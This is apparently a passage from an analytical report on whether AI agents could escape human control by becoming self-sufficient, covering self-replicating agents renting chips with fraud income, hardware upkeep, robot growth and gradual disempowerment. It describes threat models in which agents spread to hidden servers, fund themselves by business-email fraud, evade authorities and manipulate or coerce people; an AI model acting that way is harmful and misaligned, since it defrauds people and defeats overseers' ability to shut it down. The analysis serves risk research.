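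Cheating would be hard to rule out. Smugglers appear to have moved hundreds of thousands of chips past the US government in two years, about three times as many as the training run in the example would need. China and the United States would also each have to trust servers and inspectors they didn't control. Small experiments would continue, so algorithms would keep improving while the limits were in force. If the agreement collapsed, developers could apply all those improvements at once to every chip they had.

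## Whether agents could do without human suppliers

Controlling chips lets people control agents only while agents need people to supply the chips. Agents could reach three degrees of independence, each much harder than the last: obtaining time on existing chips, keeping those chips running, and making new ones.

| What agents would do for themselves | What it takes | Who supplies it now |
|---|---|---|
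| Get time on existing chips | Money, accounts, a copy of the model | Customers, banks, cloud providers, model developers |
| Keep those chips running | Electricity, cooling, networks, spare parts, repairs | Utilities, fuel and telecoms companies, server makers, technicians |
| Make new chips | Factories, lithography machines, memory, packaging, purified materials, mines | TSMC, ASML, the three memory makers and thousands of smaller suppliers |

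### Getting time on existing chips

An agent normally runs on chips that its developer or user pays for. A self-spreading agent would copy its model to other machines, pay for them with money it earned or stole, and use any surplus to rent more. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* gives a simpler motive for this than a desire to survive: training rewards agents for pursuing a task by whatever means they can find, and extra computing power helps with most tasks.

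METR analyzed the economics in 2024. A single copy of a model like Kimi K2.6 needs one server with eight H100s, which rents for about $730 a day at $3.80 per chip per hour, roughly the price in autumn 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in October 2025 implies about 15 digital workers per H100-equivalent, or nearly 120 per server. Each would have to earn about $6 a day to cover the rent, or about $110 a day if the number of workers is at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

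METR gives fraud as an example of how agents could get income. If they took 5% of the money criminals now make by impersonating colleagues and suppliers in business emails, they would have hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At the same rental price, $200 million would pay for about 750 servers with 6,000 H100s, or 0.03% of the world's AI computing power. By Epoch AI's method, agents running on these servers could do the work of about 90,000 people, with a range from 5,000 to nearly 4 million. METR likewise found no decisive barrier to a population of agents equivalent to thousands or even millions of people. It also thought the authorities would struggle to find agents spread across many small, hidden sites.

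Income would be the main obstacle for agents trying to support themselves. Anyone can download the same open-weight model and sell the same work, so competition would push the price of legitimate work down towards the cost of the chips and leave little surplus for growth. Fraud pays better, but human criminals use agents too, and banks would respond. Large buyers with long contracts also take most new chips, so a hidden population of agents would probably hold a shrinking share of the world's computing power even if it grew, though that share could still be enough to do harm.

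Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that earlier leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication, but could do many of the tasks it requires and were improving rapidly.

### Keeping the chips running

If everyone who works in data centres and on the power grid stopped work and left the machines on, electricity would probably fail first. Gas and coal plants need fuel and operators, and grid staff have to match supply to demand. Large clusters of chips make that matching harder. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 models, describes power demand changing instantly by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of chips paused or restarted together.

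Backup generators would not help for long, because data centres typically store only enough diesel for a day or two. At a 100-megawatt site with about 100,000 chips, the generators would burn roughly 650,000 litres a day, or about 20 tanker loads. A site with its own solar panels and batteries could last much longer.

If the power stayed on, shared systems, such as networks and file systems, would probably fail next. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied a cluster of 1,168 Nvidia chips at the University of Illinois over 855 days. It had eight system-wide outages. Networks caused three, file systems two, maintenance two and a tornado one, while faulty AI chips caused none. Excluding maintenance, the cluster had an outage about every five months, and engineers had to restart it each time. Agents with remote access might manage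 some of these restarts, but not one that required a new cable.

Machines in large clusters fail often. In 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every three hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* attributes 148 of them to faulty processors and 72 to the processors' high-bandwidth memory. *HardwareDx*, a Google paper by Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026), reports that clusters of 100,000 chips have a failure every 15 to 18 minutes. Such rates are a serious problem for a large training run, which often halts when one machine fails, but they matter much less to agents, which can move to another server.

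Most failures also leave the chip intact. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year with 128 second-hand V100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Of the 58 incidents it counts, 50 needed only a software reset. The other eight required replacing five ordinary processors, two network cards and one AI chip. Cloud companies usually write off servers over five or six years, but that is an accounting estimate, and these older chips were still useful.

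Larger operators report worse figures. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failures at a rate of 2% to 5% a month, many of which the manufacturer had to repair. If a share *f* of machines fails each month and nobody repairs any, the share still working after *m* months is

(1 − *f*)^*m*

If 5% of the remaining machines failed each month, half would be gone after about 14 months. At 2%, it would take about 34 months. Losses would be slower where a restart could fix the fault, but they would speed up as fans, pumps and power supplies wore out.

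Better software could offset the decline for a while. At these rates, between 54% and 78% of the machines would survive the first year. If agents could make models three times as efficient to run each year, in line with the recent pace of algorithmic progress, the surviving machines could run 1.6 to 2.4 times as many agents as before. So a population of agents with secure electricity could grow for a year or more without repairs. Cotra points out in a January 2026 essay that it could not grow indefinitely, because software improvements eventually run out.

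### Making new chips

Cotra's essay proposes a milestone called self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and equipment that could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. The agents would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct the buildings and power plants to run them. They would also have to make and repair the robots that did this work.

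Written instructions might not be enough to run chip factories. In a published debate with Cotra, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that chipmakers have a strong reason to train AI on this knowledge, since it would let them expand production, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. These replies are reasonable for a gradual handover, in which people are still there to correct mistakes, but weaker if people withdraw suddenly.

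In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI, and Lee doesn't object.

The number could fall a long way before it reaches zero. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes three points along the way, which apply to any industry. At "adequacy", machines can produce something without people, however badly. At "parity", removing the machines would hurt output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy, but says no major industry has reached it, so output would still stop entirely without people. AI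 production, which includes chip factories and power plants, is much further behind than research.

### What robots can do in 2026

When a machine in one of Google's data centres fails its tests, an AI system analyses the results and identifies which of more than 100 replaceable parts a technician should remove, reconnect or swap. Wen and colleagues report that by November 2026 the system had run for six months in more than 50 clusters, and had cut downtime by 18.3% on machines with GPUs and 16.1% on those with Google's own chips. If several repairs fail, an expert technician takes over. The system does much of the diagnosis, but people still do the repairs, even when a part only needs to be unplugged and plugged back in.

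Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots, perhaps tens of thousands, but the robots are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is their control software, which is improving quickly. Lee blames their bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Robots also use more energy than humans and break down more often. A robot isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out.

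Lee also expects specialised machines to remain cheaper than humanoids for most jobs. They might do 95% to 99% of the work while a person loads the parts and clears the jams. Google's repairs fit this pattern so far, though there the machine does the reasoning and a person does nearly all the physical work. Output per worker could rise enormously this way, but the system would still need people to run.

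### How fast robots could multiply

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that physical production could nevertheless grow much faster than it does today. They call their paper a rough note. They expect the growth to happen in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones and receive live advice on each task. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make individual workers about twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, while office workers who had lost their jobs would double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise physical output roughly tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines assemble things at the scale of atoms.

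The estimate for the second stage is based on American manufacturers, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output were new buildings and equipment, manufacturers would double their stock in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.

The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and was twice as productive per hour, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years because building new factories costs more than renting space in old ones. They then shorten it to a year or less because AI would replace much of the paid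 labor in construction. But their appendix concludes with "a few years", so the range is wider than the headline figure suggests.

Manufacturers also buy ore, electricity and transport from other industries, whose mines, power stations and ports would have to double as well. The first calculation leaves these industries out. Damon Binder's later work, summarised in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, uses tables of what each industry buys from the others and still gives a doubling time of roughly a year. But it assumes free labor, which robots cannot yet supply.

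The doubling time explains much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee. Going from 10,000 useful robots to 10 million takes about ten doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take ten years, close to Cotra's forecast. The world's stock of robots of all kinds most recently took six years to double. At that rate, ten doublings would take 60 years, close to Lee's median. Growth might also speed up as robots got cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the stock. If the rate doubles after every three, and the first doubling of the stock takes a year, ten doublings take about five and a half years.

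These timelines all start only once robots can do the work without people. Chips could also take longer than robots, because chip factories are slow to build. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a single difficult type of equipment could delay the rest.

### Whether dependence keeps people in control

For the next few years at least, agents' need for human labor is a strong argument against the most extreme outcome, because agents that killed everyone would soon have no electricity. That need may not be enough to keep them under human control, though their hardware helps, since a large cluster is a fixed, power-hungry building that its owner or a government can switch off.

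Agents' dependence on people is a weaker argument against losing control in other ways. Cotra warns that AI systems might take over while still relying on people for physical work, by manipulating or coercing some of them. They might not need to manipulate or coerce anyone. A technician who replaces a network card at Google is following a repair order and cannot know which agents will later run on the machine. The $200 million a year in the fraud example would pay 5,000 manual workers at American wages, and those workers might think they had an ordinary employer.

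The number of people needed therefore matters. If agents need tens of millions, they depend on the consent of a large part of society, but if they need only a few thousand, a small group of willing or frightened people would be enough. Lee doubts that the number could fall so low before robots can do everything, because the work is scattered across places as different as the mine in Chile and the top of a telephone pole.

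Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry that economies and governments could come to depend less on people. They argue that these institutions serve people reasonably well partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labor has made up about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI did that work, governments could come to resemble states funded by oil revenue, which need little from their citizens and tend to listen to them less. This could happen without any agent seeking power. A company that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to one that didn't, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals.

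By the same reasoning, electricians and chip engineers should keep their bargaining power longer than office workers, because robots will take over their work later. But a strike by technicians would put pressure on their employers, and would stop agents only if enough technicians struck at the same time.

Shutting down agents also does more harm as people come to rely on them. A web shop owner whose agent stops working can hire a freelance programmer, but if every agent stops on the same day, all the owners will be looking for the same freelancers. There may be fewer freelancers by then, since Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills if they believe AI will soon replace those skills. During Anthropic's outages in the spring, Retool could switch to an OpenAI model, but a general shutdown would leave no other model to switch to. A government with the legal power to order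 a general shutdown might therefore not dare to do so.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the main reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. People would still own the companies and the chips, so they would receive the income from AI, and governments could tax it. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AI served them faithfully, it would warn them that they were losing control, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that all of humanity losing power this way, despite well-behaved AI, is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues its own goals.

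This is persuasive about the owners, as long as their AI is faithful, but it gives little reassurance to anyone else. Shares and taxes protect people only while courts and tax offices enforce them, and agents may be doing much of that work too. Two other arguments in the reply are that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could be good, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. The second depends on people responding before a shutdown would do too much harm, when the problem is least visible.

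Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include only the forces that make matters worse. People organise, vote and resist, and they often react to what they expect long before it happens. Recent American votes against data centres are an example, although this opposition has so far delayed little computing power and has been more about electricity bills than agents.

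Better measurements would help settle some of this. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. Cotra wants researchers to examine all of AI production, from mines to data centres, and count the people it cannot do without. Nobody has done that count yet, so the figure of tens of millions remains a guess.
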